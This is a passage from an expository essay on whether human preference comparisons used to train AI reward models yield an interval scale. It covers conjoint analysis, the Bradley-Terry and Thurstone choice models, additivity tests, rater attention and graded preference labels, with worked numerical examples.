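Standardising scores can also give attributes a common unit, without asking about trade-offs. In *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making*, Wolfert (2026) subtracts the mean score on each attribute and divides by the standard deviation before taking a weighted sum. The unit then depends on which options are compared. His example ranks four designs on functionality, footprint and cost, and the third scores slightly higher than the fourth. If we remove the second design and recalculate with the same weights, the fourth overtakes the third, although neither has changed. A unit derived from trade-offs doesn't have this problem, because each option's total depends only on its own levels.

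### What a finite sequence leaves open

The standard sequence gives values only for 6, 3, 1 and 0 errors. Since 3 errors has a value of 1 and 1 error has a value of 2, the value of 2 errors must lie between 1 and 2, but 1.1 fits the rater's judgements as well as 1.9 does. We could narrow this range with a smaller exchange, such as a change in clarity worth half as much. A smaller exchange doesn't help between 1 error and none, because an answer can't contain half an error.

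Researchers often fill the gaps with assumptions. Auriau and colleagues describe a method, UTA, that assumes each attribute's value changes linearly between points chosen in advance. Under that assumption, 2 errors are worth 1.5. Even then, infinitely many sets of part-worths usually fit a finite list of preferences, and some researchers accept only conclusions that hold for every set that fits.

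Raters who compare finished answers give even less information, because they seldom get to name the attribute level that would produce a tie. If a rater prefers a clear answer with 5 errors to a muddled one with 3, but prefers the muddled one to a clear answer with 7, we know only that a clear answer would tie with the muddled one at between 5 and 7 errors.

Errors of judgement also build up along the sequence, because each reply is the starting point for the next question. Suppose each reply has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 steps. After nine steps, the standard deviation of the total error is 0.2 × √9 = 0.6 steps. A constant bias grows faster. If the rater overshoots by 0.1 steps every time, the ninth level is 0.9 steps out of place. Comparing distant levels directly, as in the test with the polished answer, can reveal this drift.

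### Conjoint analysis

Conjoint analysis estimates all the part-worths together from many choices, which avoids chained questions and exact ties. Brauner (2026), in *From Prompts to Preferences*, traces it to mathematical psychology and notes that it spread through marketing research. In its now-standard form, also called a discrete choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between profiles that each combine one level of every attribute.

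The researcher first chooses the attributes and their levels. Brauner built a survey platform that allows at most six attributes with two to four levels each, because longer lists tire respondents and require larger samples. The platform can use a language model to suggest attributes, but he insists that researchers justify their choice from theory.

A full factorial design contains every combination of levels. Six attributes with four levels each give 4,096 profiles, so researchers select a fraction. In an orthogonal fraction, the attributes vary independently of one another across the profiles, so researchers can estimate their separate effects. Alternatively, a computer can search for the set of profiles that gives the most precise part-worth estimates overall. Brauner's platform does this by maximising a measure called D-efficiency.

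A small fraction can hide interactions between attributes. Here is half of the full design for three attributes with two levels each:

| Errors | Clarity | Cites sources |
|---|---|---|
| None | Clear | Yes |
| None | Muddled | No |
| Some | Clear | No |
| Some | Muddled | Yes |

For any two attributes, each combination of levels appears exactly once, so the design is orthogonal. But an answer cites sources exactly when it is both correct and clear, or neither. If raters value clarity more in correct answers and don't care about sources, the analysis will still assign a positive part-worth to citing sources.

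The statistical model then links the part-worths to the choices. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), which compares the decisions of language models with those of people in an immigration experiment, uses the usual model. The utility of a profile is the sum of its part-worths plus a random error from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. When there are two profiles, the log-odds of choosing the first equal its sum of part-worths minus the second's. This is the Bradley-Terry model with each reward replaced by a sum over attributes. The analyst also has to choose a zero for each attribute, typically by giving one reference level a part-worth of 0.

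Suppose that raters make many choices between answers with 3 errors or none, muddled or clear:

| First option | Second option | Share choosing the first | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 errors, muddled | 3 errors, muddled | 88% | 2 |
| 3 errors, clear | 3 errors, muddled | 73% | 1 |
| 0 errors, muddled | 3 errors, clear | 73% | 1 |

In the first row, removing three errors has a part-worth of 2, and in the second, clarity has a part-worth of 1. The third row is consistent with these values, since 2 − 1 = 1. Removing three errors is worth twice as much as clarity, as in the standard sequence.

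But the unit here comes from the randomness of the choices. If the random errors have scale s, the log-odds equal the difference in value divided by s. Doubling s would halve the log-odds to 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the shares would fall to 73%, 62% and 62%. Halving every part-worth while keeping s fixed would produce exactly the same shares, so we cannot tell from the data which has changed. The usual solution is to set s to 1. The 2 to 1 ratio between the part-worths does not depend on s, but their absolute size has no meaning apart from the noise. If a perfectly consistent rater chose the better answer 100% of the time in every row, the logit would have no finite estimates, even though she would be ideal for building a standard sequence.

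### Why a fitted sum does not show that preferences are additive

A logit that contains only part-worths is additive: each attribute contributes the same amount to the log-odds regardless of the others, even if raters' choices don't follow that pattern. Suppose raters prefer a clear answer to a muddled one 88% of the time when both are free of errors, but only 50% of the time when both contain errors. In log-odds, clarity is worth 2 in the first case and 0 in the second. If the experiment has equal numbers of each kind of pair, the clear answer wins 69% of the time overall, and the estimated part-worth of clarity is 0.80. If nine in ten pairs are free of errors, the estimate is 1.68. The estimate changes with the mix of pairs even though the raters' preferences stay the same, and neither estimate matches the value of clarity in either kind of pair.

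Political scientists often estimate such an average deliberately, usually the average marginal component effect. This is the average change in a profile's chance of being chosen when one attribute changes, taken over the levels of the other attributes in the design. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) illustrates it with 5,000 simulated choices between political candidates, in which the effect of a candidate's party depends on their region. The regression includes only separate terms for party and region, which is enough to estimate average effects, but those averages are not the part-worths of an additive scale.

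Adding interaction terms to the logit partially tests additivity. If they improve the fit, the log-odds are not additive, but the order of the answers may still have an additive representation. For example, the interaction in the earlier scores of 20, 10, 2 and 1 disappears when we take logarithms. Ruling out every additive representation requires evidence that the order itself violates independence or a cancellation condition.

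### A choice experiment on health chatbots

Wang, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Women’s Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women’s Health*, surveyed 957 women at a hospital in Hebei Province, China. They described hypothetical chatbots by six attributes: accuracy, ease of understanding, monthly cost, collection of background information, practical usefulness and the kind of knowledge provided. They selected 25 of the 3,200 profiles in the full factorial design and paired one, the fixed reference, with each of the other 24. Each woman saw six of these pairs plus one repeat, and had the option of choosing neither chatbot.

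In their logit model, each additional yuan of monthly cost lowered a chatbot's value by 0.095. The most preferred levels of four other attributes had these part-worths, relative to the reference level of each attribute:

| Level | Part-worth | Willingness to pay (yuan a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Very practical information | 1.085 | 11.45 |
| 100% accuracy | 0.940 | 9.92 |
| Very easy to understand | 0.907 | 9.57 |
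| Knowledge of diseases | 0.752 | 7.93 |

Whether the chatbot collected background information made no significant difference.

The last column is each part-worth divided by the cost coefficient, 0.095 per yuan, apart from rounding. Noise shrinks both numbers by the same factor, so it cancels, and the result is a trade-off in yuan, a unit that people understand. But the model has only one coefficient for cost, so the step from 0 to 5 yuan counts exactly as much in it as the step from 15 to 20. A standard sequence could have tested this assumption. The weight of cost also depends on the range of prices. Over the full 20 yuan, cost is worth 1.9, more than any level in the table, but it would have been worth half as much if the highest price had been 10 yuan.

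The design also leaves little room to test additivity. Twenty-five profiles provide at most 24 independent differences in value. Estimating a separate part-worth for every level, including each price, takes 18 of them, and estimating every interaction between two attributes would take another 132.

Wang and colleagues began their fieldwork in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so their results are weak evidence about what people want from current systems. A more recent experiment, *Choosing the Future of Learning*, asked 1,705 people to make 12 choices each between GPT-based educational tools that varied on nine attributes. It used a mixed logit model, which allows part-worths to differ between respondents. Accuracy was again among the strongest influences on their choices, along with "subjective norm", meaning what people around the respondent think she should do.

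### When the options are actual answers

Both experiments were about the features of a tool. A researcher can change "80% accurate" to "90% accurate" in a description without changing any other word. In an actual answer, however, correcting an error may take an extra sentence, and adding sources makes the text longer.

Brauner also suggests that tables of attributes may encourage respondents to consider each attribute separately instead of forming an overall impression. If so, the format itself makes additive preferences more likely, and part-worths from a table may not apply when people read whole answers. His platform can instead use a language model to turn each profile into a short text. Researchers can put some attributes into the content and use others to control the style, which comes close to a conjoint experiment on AI responses. However, his demonstration used images of care robots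 and had 55 participants.

Collecting ordinary model outputs and measuring their attributes afterwards is easier, but the attributes then vary together. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the output of higher intended quality was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original human comparisons. Regression cannot reliably separate the effects of two attributes that almost always favour the same output. In a follow-up, 12 returning annotators made 300 judgements between the original excellent outputs and new, longer ones, but this still did not isolate the effect of length from that of substantive quality.

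Statistical controls work better when attributes overlap less. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) estimated the effects of formatting, length and language together, using votes from the French chatbot arena Compar:IA. Many of the associations overlapped, and those for bold text and varied vocabulary were the most stable. A regression can adjust only for measured attributes, though. A single part-worth for length would also average over differences between contexts. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), responses one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher, but the association was stronger for longer prompts and controversial topics.

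A more controlled approach is to rewrite an answer so that only one attribute changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes doing this exactly as intractable, and instead instructs language models to change one attribute and as little else as possible. *RATE* (2024) checks such rewrites by reversing them. If a rewrite changed only the sentiment of a text, a second rewrite that restored the sentiment should also restore the original distribution of reward-model scores. The second rewrite did not restore that distribution, which indicates that the rewriting had also changed other things.

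The method compares rewritten texts with each other, so that both contain traces of rewriting. The same design could work for human raters, but the unwanted changes cancel only if they affect preference equally in both texts. Using several rewrites of each answer would average out accidental differences in wording, but it wouldn't remove a change that always accompanies the attribute, such as the extra length from adding sources.

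Factorial experiments on real answers are feasible when the attributes are coarse. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) varied the correctness and length of language-model responses and estimated their interaction. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) crossed answer correctness with the presence of explanations and sources. For correct answers without sources, adding an explanation raised participants' agreement from 67.2% to 78.2%. But these experiments measured accuracy and agreement, and someone can agree with an answer without preferring it, so they do not provide part-worths for preference.

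### Lotteries and comparisons of differences

Choices between lotteries, as well as trade-offs between attributes, can produce an interval scale, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed. In the first table, the best answer has a total of 4 and the worst has a total of 0. We assign them utilities of 1 and 0. A rater then chooses between a muddled answer with 1 error, whose total is 2, and a gamble that yields either the best answer or the worst. If she is indifferent when the chance of the best answer is p, the utility of the muddled answer is p.

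Her ranking of gambles must satisfy the same four axioms that Whitfill and Slocum impose on preferences over models, but it does not have to be additive over attributes. People often violate the independence axiom for gambles, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s.

The two scales can rank the answers identically but space them differently. The additive scale puts the muddled answer halfway between the worst and the best. But a rater who dislikes the risk of a very bad answer might choose a gamble between those two over the muddled answer only if the chance of getting the best were at least 71%. This would happen if her lottery utility were the square root of the additive total, since √2/√4 is about 0.71.

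We can test whether they agree by offering her two gambles, each with equal chances:

- a clear answer with no errors, or a muddled answer with 6 errors
- a muddled answer with no errors, or a clear answer with 6 errors

Both gambles give the same chance of each level of errors and of clarity, so she must be indifferent between them if her lottery utility is a sum over attributes. If her lottery utility is the square root instead, she prefers the second gamble, whose mean utility is about 1.37 rather than 1, because it avoids the answer that is bad in both respects. If she is indifferent in every such comparison, her lottery utility is additive and therefore matches the conjoint scale except for the choice of zero and unit.

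Another method is to ask directly whether the improvement from answer A to answer B is larger than the improvement from C to D. To yield an interval scale, these judgements must form a consistent order. The differences must also add up, meaning that if the improvement from A to B is at least as large as that from D to E, and the improvement from B to C is at least as large as that from E to F, then the improvement from A to C must be at least as large as that from D to F. The method also needs versions of solvability and the Archimedean condition.

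This scale matches the conjoint scale if the rater considers any given change in one attribute, such as from muddled to clear, an equally large improvement whatever the levels of the other attributes. But she could consider that change a bigger improvement in an accurate answer than in one with 6 errors, even if her ranking of the answers fits a sum perfectly. Her judgements of differences also need not match her choices between lotteries. She may judge an answer to be exactly halfway between two others and still prefer it to an even chance of either, because she dislikes risk.

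## Do choice frequencies already give an interval scale?

Developers usually collect simple choices, rather than asking raters for ties, gambles or comparisons of differences. They infer the size of a difference from how often raters choose one answer over the other. If raters prefer A to B 95% of the time and B to C only 55% of the time, the reward model learns to score A and B further apart than B and C. These scores can form an interval scale if raters' choices vary in the way the model assumes. But the scale then measures how reliably raters tell answers apart, which can be very different from how much the difference matters.

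### Three models of a choice

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that the same object makes a slightly different impression each time a person judges it. The impressions follow a normal distribution around the object's average, and the person chooses whichever object makes the stronger impression on that occasion. Two objects with similar averages often change places, while two with distant averages seldom do. In the simplest version all the distributions have the same spread and vary independently, so that

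P(A over B) = Φ( (u_A − u_B) / s ).

Here u_A and u_B are the averages, s is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. We can invert this formula to turn a frequency into a distance. If people choose A 73% of the time, u_A is about 0.6 s above u_B.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry started from a different formula in 1952. They gave each object a positive strength γ and set

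P(A over B) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B).

The odds of choosing A are then γ_A to γ_B. If the reward r is the logarithm of the strength γ, the probability of choosing A is σ(r_A − r_B), the form used in reward modelling. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, who called the γ values "playing strengths".

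In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from the axiom that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever other options are on offer. Suppose a rater who sees A, B and C together picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If we remove C, the ratio of 67 to 24 must stay the same, so she picks A about 74% of the time. The shares from the larger set can therefore serve as the strengths in the formula.

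The axiom fails when options are near copies of each other. Suppose a rater is equally likely to choose a detailed answer and a short one, and we add a second detailed answer that is almost identical to the first. The axiom implies that she will choose each of the three a third of the time. But if she first decides between detailed and short, she will still choose the short one half the time. Economists call this the red bus–blue bus problem.

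### From the model to the loss

The Bradley-Terry loss follows from maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. If the judgements are independent, their joint probability is the product of σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. Maximising this product is equivalent to minimising its negative logarithm, which is a sum over comparisons. Each comparison contributes −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), the loss given earlier.

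To see how this loss turns a frequency into a distance, suppose that many raters judge the same pair and a share p of them choose A. Write d for the gap r_A − r_B. The average loss is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d),

and its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − p. The loss is therefore smallest when σ(d) = p, which means that d = log( p/(1 − p) ). For p = 73% the best gap is 1. If the current gap is larger than this, the derivative is positive and training reduces it, and if it is smaller, training increases it.

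### Do the distances add up?

We need at least three answers to test the model, because with only two, some gap in reward fits any given frequency strictly between 0 and 100%. Suppose raters choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. Each gap is 1, so the gap between A and C must be 2, and raters should choose A over C about 88% of the time (odds of 2.7 to 1 multiplied by 2.7 to 1 are about 7.4 to 1). If they choose A over C 95% of the time instead, the gap for that pair is 2.9, and no three rewards fit all three frequencies.

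Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that a set of rewards can fit the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. In the example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The number of checks grows quickly with the number of answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but ten rewards have only nine independent differences, which leaves 36 independent checks that the model could fail.

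Thurstone's model passes and fails on almost the same data. Given the same two frequencies of 73%, it predicts that raters choose A over C 89% of the time. Distinguishing 88% from 89% would take thousands of judgements of one pair. The models differ much more about pairs on which raters nearly always agree. The table shows how large a gap each model infers from a frequency, using the gap for 73% as the unit:

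| Share choosing the better answer | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 |

These differences affect training. With this unit and β = 1, a gap of 6.9 makes the trained model's odds of giving the better answer about 1,000 times the reference model's, while a gap of 5.0 makes them only about 150 times the reference model's. An interval scale is supposed to fix the ratios of differences, but here those ratios depend on whether we choose a logistic or a normal curve, and it is hard to tell from ordinary data which is right.

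A weaker test covers both models. Fang and colleagues note that a large family of models, in which the choice depends only on the difference between two numbers, implies strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if raters usually prefer A to B and B to C, they must choose A over C at least as often as they choose A over B or B over C. A frequency of 65% for A over C would therefore rule out the whole family if either of the other two frequencies were higher.

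### Why errors carry the information

Noisy choices can yield a better scale than perfect ones. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove a result of this kind in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, for agents that act in a series of steps. Raters compare records of behaviour, each with a total reward. An unlimited number of comparisons determines the differences between total rewards if the raters err as the Bradley-Terry model describes, with a known level of noise, but determines only the order of the totals if the raters never err.

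A rater who never errs makes the same choices whether the rewards are 0, 1 and 3, as in the earlier example, or their square roots, 0, 1 and 1.73. A Bradley-Terry rater chooses the best response over the middle one 88% of the time in the first case and 68% in the second.

We can sometimes learn more from the order of items when each item is made up of parts. Skalse and colleagues show that in some environments, error-free comparisons determine the reward of every possible step, up to the choice of unit. This works because a record's total reward is the sum of the rewards of its steps, so the raters' ordering shows how the steps trade off. Additive conjoint measurement relies on the same fact. In other environments, the comparisons stay the same under any change to the step rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero.

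The result for noisy raters depends on how the errors arise. Suppose a rater picks the better answer 90% of the time and misclicks the other 10%, regardless of which answers she is comparing. Her choice frequencies then give only the order of the answers. Skalse and colleagues warn that many kinds of noise lack the property their proof needs, and that people are unlikely to follow the assumed model exactly.

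### The Rasch model and conjoint measurement

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether a model of this kind counts as measurement. Their example is the Rasch model for tests, which Georg Rasch published in 1960. In this model, each person has an ability, each question has a difficulty, and the probability of a correct answer is σ(ability − difficulty). This is the Bradley-Terry formula for a contest between a person and a question.

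*The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) presents the Rasch model as a special case of conjoint theory. The two attributes are the person and the question, and the probability of a correct answer takes the place of preference. Since this probability rises with ability minus difficulty, ranking all person-question pairs by it gives an order that satisfies independence and double cancellation. Perline and colleagues saw an advantage in the model's randomness, which allows for some errors. Conjoint theory describes a respondent who never errs, which makes it hard to apply to real data. They tried both approaches on two data sets. The cancellation conditions held well in an intelligence test taken by Danish troops, but a questionnaire about convicts' parole violated them considerably.

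The same reasoning applies to comparisons of AI outputs. The first answer in a comparison can be treated as one attribute and its rival as the other, with part-worths r and −r. Double cancellation then requires that if raters choose A over B at least as often as D over E, and B over C at least as often as E over F, they also choose A over C at least as often as D over F. This condition doesn't require a logistic curve. If each answer in a series beats the next 73% of the time, the answers form a standard sequence under any model in which the frequency depends only on the difference in r. Someone with enough answers, and enough judgements of each pair, could therefore build an interval scale without assuming a particular form of noise.

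Andrew Kyngdon objected in 2008 that the Rasch model doesn't represent a genuine empirical relational system, which is a set of things with observable relations among them. We can see that one rod is longer than another. When a person answers a test question, usually only once, we can see whether the answer is right but not the probability behind it. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008), a reply to Kyngdon, concedes that fitting a Rasch model doesn't automatically produce a conjoint representation, but maintains that it could in principle. According to the reply, whether it does depends on what one accepts as an empirical relational system, which is an unsettled philosophical question.

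For reward models, much of the dispute depends on whether anyone has collected repeated judgements. If 500 raters judge each of several pairs, researchers can observe, subject to sampling error, whether raters chose A over B more often than C over D, and can use such comparisons to test the cancellation condition. If they fit the model without testing the condition, they get rewards whether or not it holds. Kyngdon later tested cancellation conditions on answers to reading questions. The conditions held only after he rearranged the table in a way that conflicted with the accepted difficulties of the questions.

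### When raters judge each pair only once

Whitfill and Slocum point out that preference data sets for language models typically contain only one comparison of any two responses. The observed frequency for a pair is then 0 or 100%, which isn't enough to tell whether the true frequency is 55% or 99%. The Bradley-Terry loss for that pair also has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' scores grows.

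Lester Ford gave the general condition for finite estimates in 1957. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other. If an answer has won all its comparisons, this condition fails and the answer's estimated reward goes to infinity. Fang and colleagues mention the common remedy of penalizing large rewards. The penalty then determines how far the undefeated answer's estimated reward is above the others.

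Even with many judgements of each pair, the comparisons must link all the items. If raters compare A with B and C with D, but never A or B with C or D, we can add 5 to the rewards of both A and B without changing any predicted choice. Comparisons in RLHF never link two prompts, so each prompt has its own zero, which is harmless for training. The unit is a bigger problem, because rewards for different prompts share one only if raters are equally noisy on all of them. If raters' errors have twice the spread on medical questions as on poems, the same difference in value produces half the log-odds on the medical questions.

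The neural network makes up for the missing repetitions. Developers fit one function that computes a reward from the text of the prompt and response, instead of fitting a separate number for each response. Similar texts get similar rewards, so the network in effect groups similar pairs. Suppose 100 pairs each contain one answer with a source and one without, and raters choose the sourced answer in 73 of them. The network can then learn a reward gap of 1 between the two kinds of answer, although nobody judged any pair twice. It can also score responses that no rater has seen.

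The learned gap is then determined by how often raters choose one output over the other across all the pairs that the network treats as alike. If those pairs differ in ways that matter to raters, the gap can be wrong for all of them, just as a single part-worth for clarity was wrong when clarity mattered only in answers free of errors.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimising the loss is equivalent to minimising the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true choice probabilities and those the rewards predict, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the network is flexible enough, training with unlimited data recovers the right probabilities for the pairs that appear. If the model is wrong or the network isn't flexible enough,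 training finds the closest average fit, which changes when developers collect a different mix of pairs. With limited data, how fast training learns the rewards depends on the margin between the responses in a pair and on how well the comparisons connect the responses.

They also identify a way of generating data for which the Bradley-Terry model always holds. If the developer draws the winning response and the losing response independently for each prompt, the reward equals

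log( probability of the response among winners / probability among losers ).

Pukdee and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange this by using one generator for good responses and another for bad ones. The model would then fit perfectly, but the rewards could have little to do with how strongly anyone prefers one response to another. Suppose a misspelt answer makes up 10% of the good generator's output and 20% of the bad one's, while a dangerous answer makes up 0.5% and 1%. Both get a reward of log(1/2), or about −0.69, because each is half as common in the good generator's output as in the bad one's. Passing the additivity test therefore shows that the log-odds behave like differences, but not what those differences measure.

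### A spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice

Whitfill and Slocum make this objection with two pairs of responses. In the first pair, the responses differ only by an obvious spelling mistake in one of them. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously incorrect medical advice. Raters would reject the misspelt response and the dangerous one almost every time, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns about the same size to the two improvements.

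Suppose one pair of responses differs by a spelling mistake and another by a piece of dangerous advice. If raters choose the better response 99% of the time in both pairs, both gaps are 4.6 in log-odds. If the prompts are equally common, training then favours correcting two spelling mistakes (a total gain of 9.2) over correcting one piece of dangerous advice (a gain of 4.6).

More data would not solve the problem, because even if we knew both frequencies exactly, they would measure only how often raters notice the flaw and act on it. Estimating frequencies this close to 100% also takes many judgements. The difference between 99% and 99.9% is 2.3 in reward, but if the true frequency is 99%, a hundred raters will still all agree 37% of the time.

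Thurstone's full model explains why a trivial difference can produce near-unanimous choices. In the full version, impressions of two objects can be correlated, and the spread of their difference is

s = √( s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B ),

where s_A and s_B are the spreads of the two impressions and ρ is their correlation. Two texts that differ by one misspelt word share everything else. If a rater is in a generous mood, or misreads a paragraph, it affects both impressions equally. Suppose each impression has a spread of 1 and the correlation is 0.995. Then s is 0.1, and a difference in value of only 0.2 produces the better choice 98% of the time. For two unrelated texts with a correlation of 0, s is 1.41, and it takes a difference of 2.83 to reach the same frequency. The second difference is about 14 times the first. The standard Bradley-Terry model uses the same noise for every pair, so it can't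 represent this.

A defender can accept all this and reply that choice frequencies measure discriminability, meaning how reliably people can tell which of two things is better. Psychologists have long studied this quantity, and it has an interval scale if the frequencies meet the cancellation condition. It may also be a reasonable proxy for importance in some cases. For example, when answers to one question differ only in the number of factual errors, raters probably notice larger differences more reliably.

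But training maximises a mean, and a mean of discriminability is hard to justify as a goal. It values avoiding a trivial flaw as much as avoiding an equally obvious disaster. A developer who cares only about winning comparisons against a rival model should instead maximise the frequency of winning, which is a different function of the same data. Raising the chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the reward, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%, but the first change wins only 9 more comparisons in a thousand, while the second wins about 410 more.

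Whitfill and Slocum also offer empirical evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, from raters who stated how much they would pay for the better response. The stated amounts cluster more tightly around the centre than a logistic distribution would, and have thinner tails. This is weak evidence on its own, because the model assumes logistic noise only when raters judge one pair repeatedly. It doesn't predict the spread of values over 25,000 different pairs, which depends on how the researchers selected them. Whitfill and Slocum's argument from two imagined pairs is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the noise.

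### Differences that raters miss

Frequencies can also understate large differences. A fluent answer with a subtle but serious error may win half its comparisons against a correct one, because half the raters fail to notice the error. The Bradley-Terry model then concludes that the answers are equally good. Xing describes such a comparison as hard because the difference is hidden, as opposed to hard because the answers are close, and proposes the model

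log-odds = default + attention × (difference in value).

"Value" here means the rater's assessment after considering everything relevant. Attention, which can't be negative, is how strongly the difference in value affects the rater's choice. The default covers other influences, such as the order of the answers or a habit of picking the more confident one. Xing borrows the equation's form from an economic theory in which people ration attention because it takes effort, but treats that form as an assumption about the data.

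If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, attention only changes the scale's unit. If attention varies between pairs, the Bradley-Terry model can get even the order of the answers wrong. In a numerical version of Xing's example, answers A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0.

| Pair | Difference in value | Attention | Log-odds | Share choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
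| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

In each pair, most raters choose correctly. But when we fit the Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of each comparison, the rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B comes first because its large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. The additivity test detects the problem because the first and third rows together imply that A beats C 92% of the time.

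The test doesn't reveal every distortion. Suppose each answer gets a fixed bonus for a familiar format. The bonuses add up around a loop just as values do, so the log-odds pass the test and the reward includes the bonus. Xing proves that any values can explain any set of choice frequencies if we are free to choose the default for each pair. Even when all the defaults are zero, every set of values that agrees with the majority on each pair fits perfectly, given suitable levels of attention, so the frequencies determine only the order of the values.

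This impossibility result is strong partly because it lets attention and defaults take a different value for every pair, and a model with that much freedom can fit anything. Someone who could show that attention depends only on, say, the length and subject of the answers might be able to separate it from value. That evidence has to come from outside the comparisons, because a log-odds of 0.5 could be a value difference of 0.5 with full attention or 5 with a tenth of it, and more labels of the same kind don't help to separate the two. Even when the level of attention is known, establishing which answer is better takes about a hundred times as many labels with a tenth of the attention as with full attention.

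Xing applied the additivity test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two language models. The items are whole models, not single responses, so one pair can collect many votes. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained, measured by weighted sum of squares. If additivity held exactly, chance would leave 2.5% unexplained on average, and 4.2% or more less than 1% of the time. The votes therefore depart from exact additivity, but the departure is small, and it is only borderline significant when ties count as half a win for each model. Uneven attention is one possible cause, but pooling votes from different people and prompts can also produce loops that don't sum to zero.

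Response times might provide some of the missing information. Xing analysed 31,854 judgements in which 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true differences were known. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The log-odds rose six times as steeply with the true difference for some people as for others, so people differ in attention or eyesight.

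However, the bars don't show whether response times can distinguish a close pair from a hidden difference. A rater who never notices a false claim in a fluent answer has no reason to spend a different amount of time on it than on a true one. A more direct method is to change how much attention raters pay, for instance by giving a second group more time and a list of the claims to check. If the share choosing the correct answer rises from 50% to 90%, the difference was hidden from the first group. If it stays at 50%, either the answers are close or the extra help was not enough.

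## Can raters report how much better one answer is?

Choice frequencies don't show how much a difference matters, so some developers ask raters directly. A rater can call one answer "slightly better" or "much better", score each answer separately, or say how much she would pay to get the better one. Developers can also use indirect signs of preference strength, such as how quickly she decides. A consistent ordering of improvements by size can in principle be enough for an interval scale, but raters judge few pairs and use few labels, so developers also have to assume which steps are equal.

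### Graded labels as margins and weights

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) released a data set with graded labels. For most pairs of responses, three to five raters chose among six labels, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", coded as −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. Raters could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie.

Wang and colleagues then averaged the three most similar labels for each pair and rounded the result. Averaging treats the codes as an interval scale. If two raters say "slightly better" (1) and one says "much better" (3), the average is 1.67, which rounds to "better" (2). Codes of 1, 5 and 6 would keep the labels in the same order, but the average would be 2.67, which is closest to "slightly better".

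The raters often disagreed about how much better one answer was. On a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their raw labels scored 0.489. The score rose to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the pairs where even those three differed widely. This rise is poor evidence of reliability, because discarding labels that disagree raises agreement whatever the raters meant by them.

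One way to use the labels in training is to demand a larger reward gap where the preference is stronger. Meta did this for its model Llama 2 in 2023, by subtracting a margin m inside the usual loss:

−log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m ).

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats preference strength as an ordinal label k and by default sets the margin to k. It calls these "equally spaced operational margins". The equal spacing is a training setting, and nobody has measured it.

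Margins help only a little in the earlier example, where one pair differed by a spelling mistake and the other by dangerous medical advice. Raters chose the better response 99% of the time in both pairs, so both gaps were 4.6. Suppose they always label the first difference "slightly better" (m = 1) and the second "much better" (m = 3). The loss with margins is then smallest at gaps of about 5.6 and 7.6, because at such high frequencies the margin is roughly added to the original gap. Correcting two spelling mistakes still gains more reward (11.2) than correcting one piece of dangerous advice (7.6). Multiplying both margins by a large number would bring the ratio of the gaps close to 3 to 1, but only because the developer coded the labels as 1 and 3.

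Wang and colleagues proposed multiplying the whole loss by m instead. This has the same effect as including a "much better" comparison three times in the data. In the example, both gaps stay at 4.6, because tripling the weight of every judgement of a pair doesn't change which gap fits those judgements best. But when the network can't fit all pairs at once, it fits the heavily weighted ones more closely.

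A third approach turns each label into a probability. If the label "better" stands for 85%, the loss is smallest when the gap equals the log-odds of 85%, or 1.73. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give examples of the numbers that developers have used:

| Label | Margin | Probability | Gap that fits the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 95% | 2.94 |
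| Better | 2 | 85% | 1.73 |
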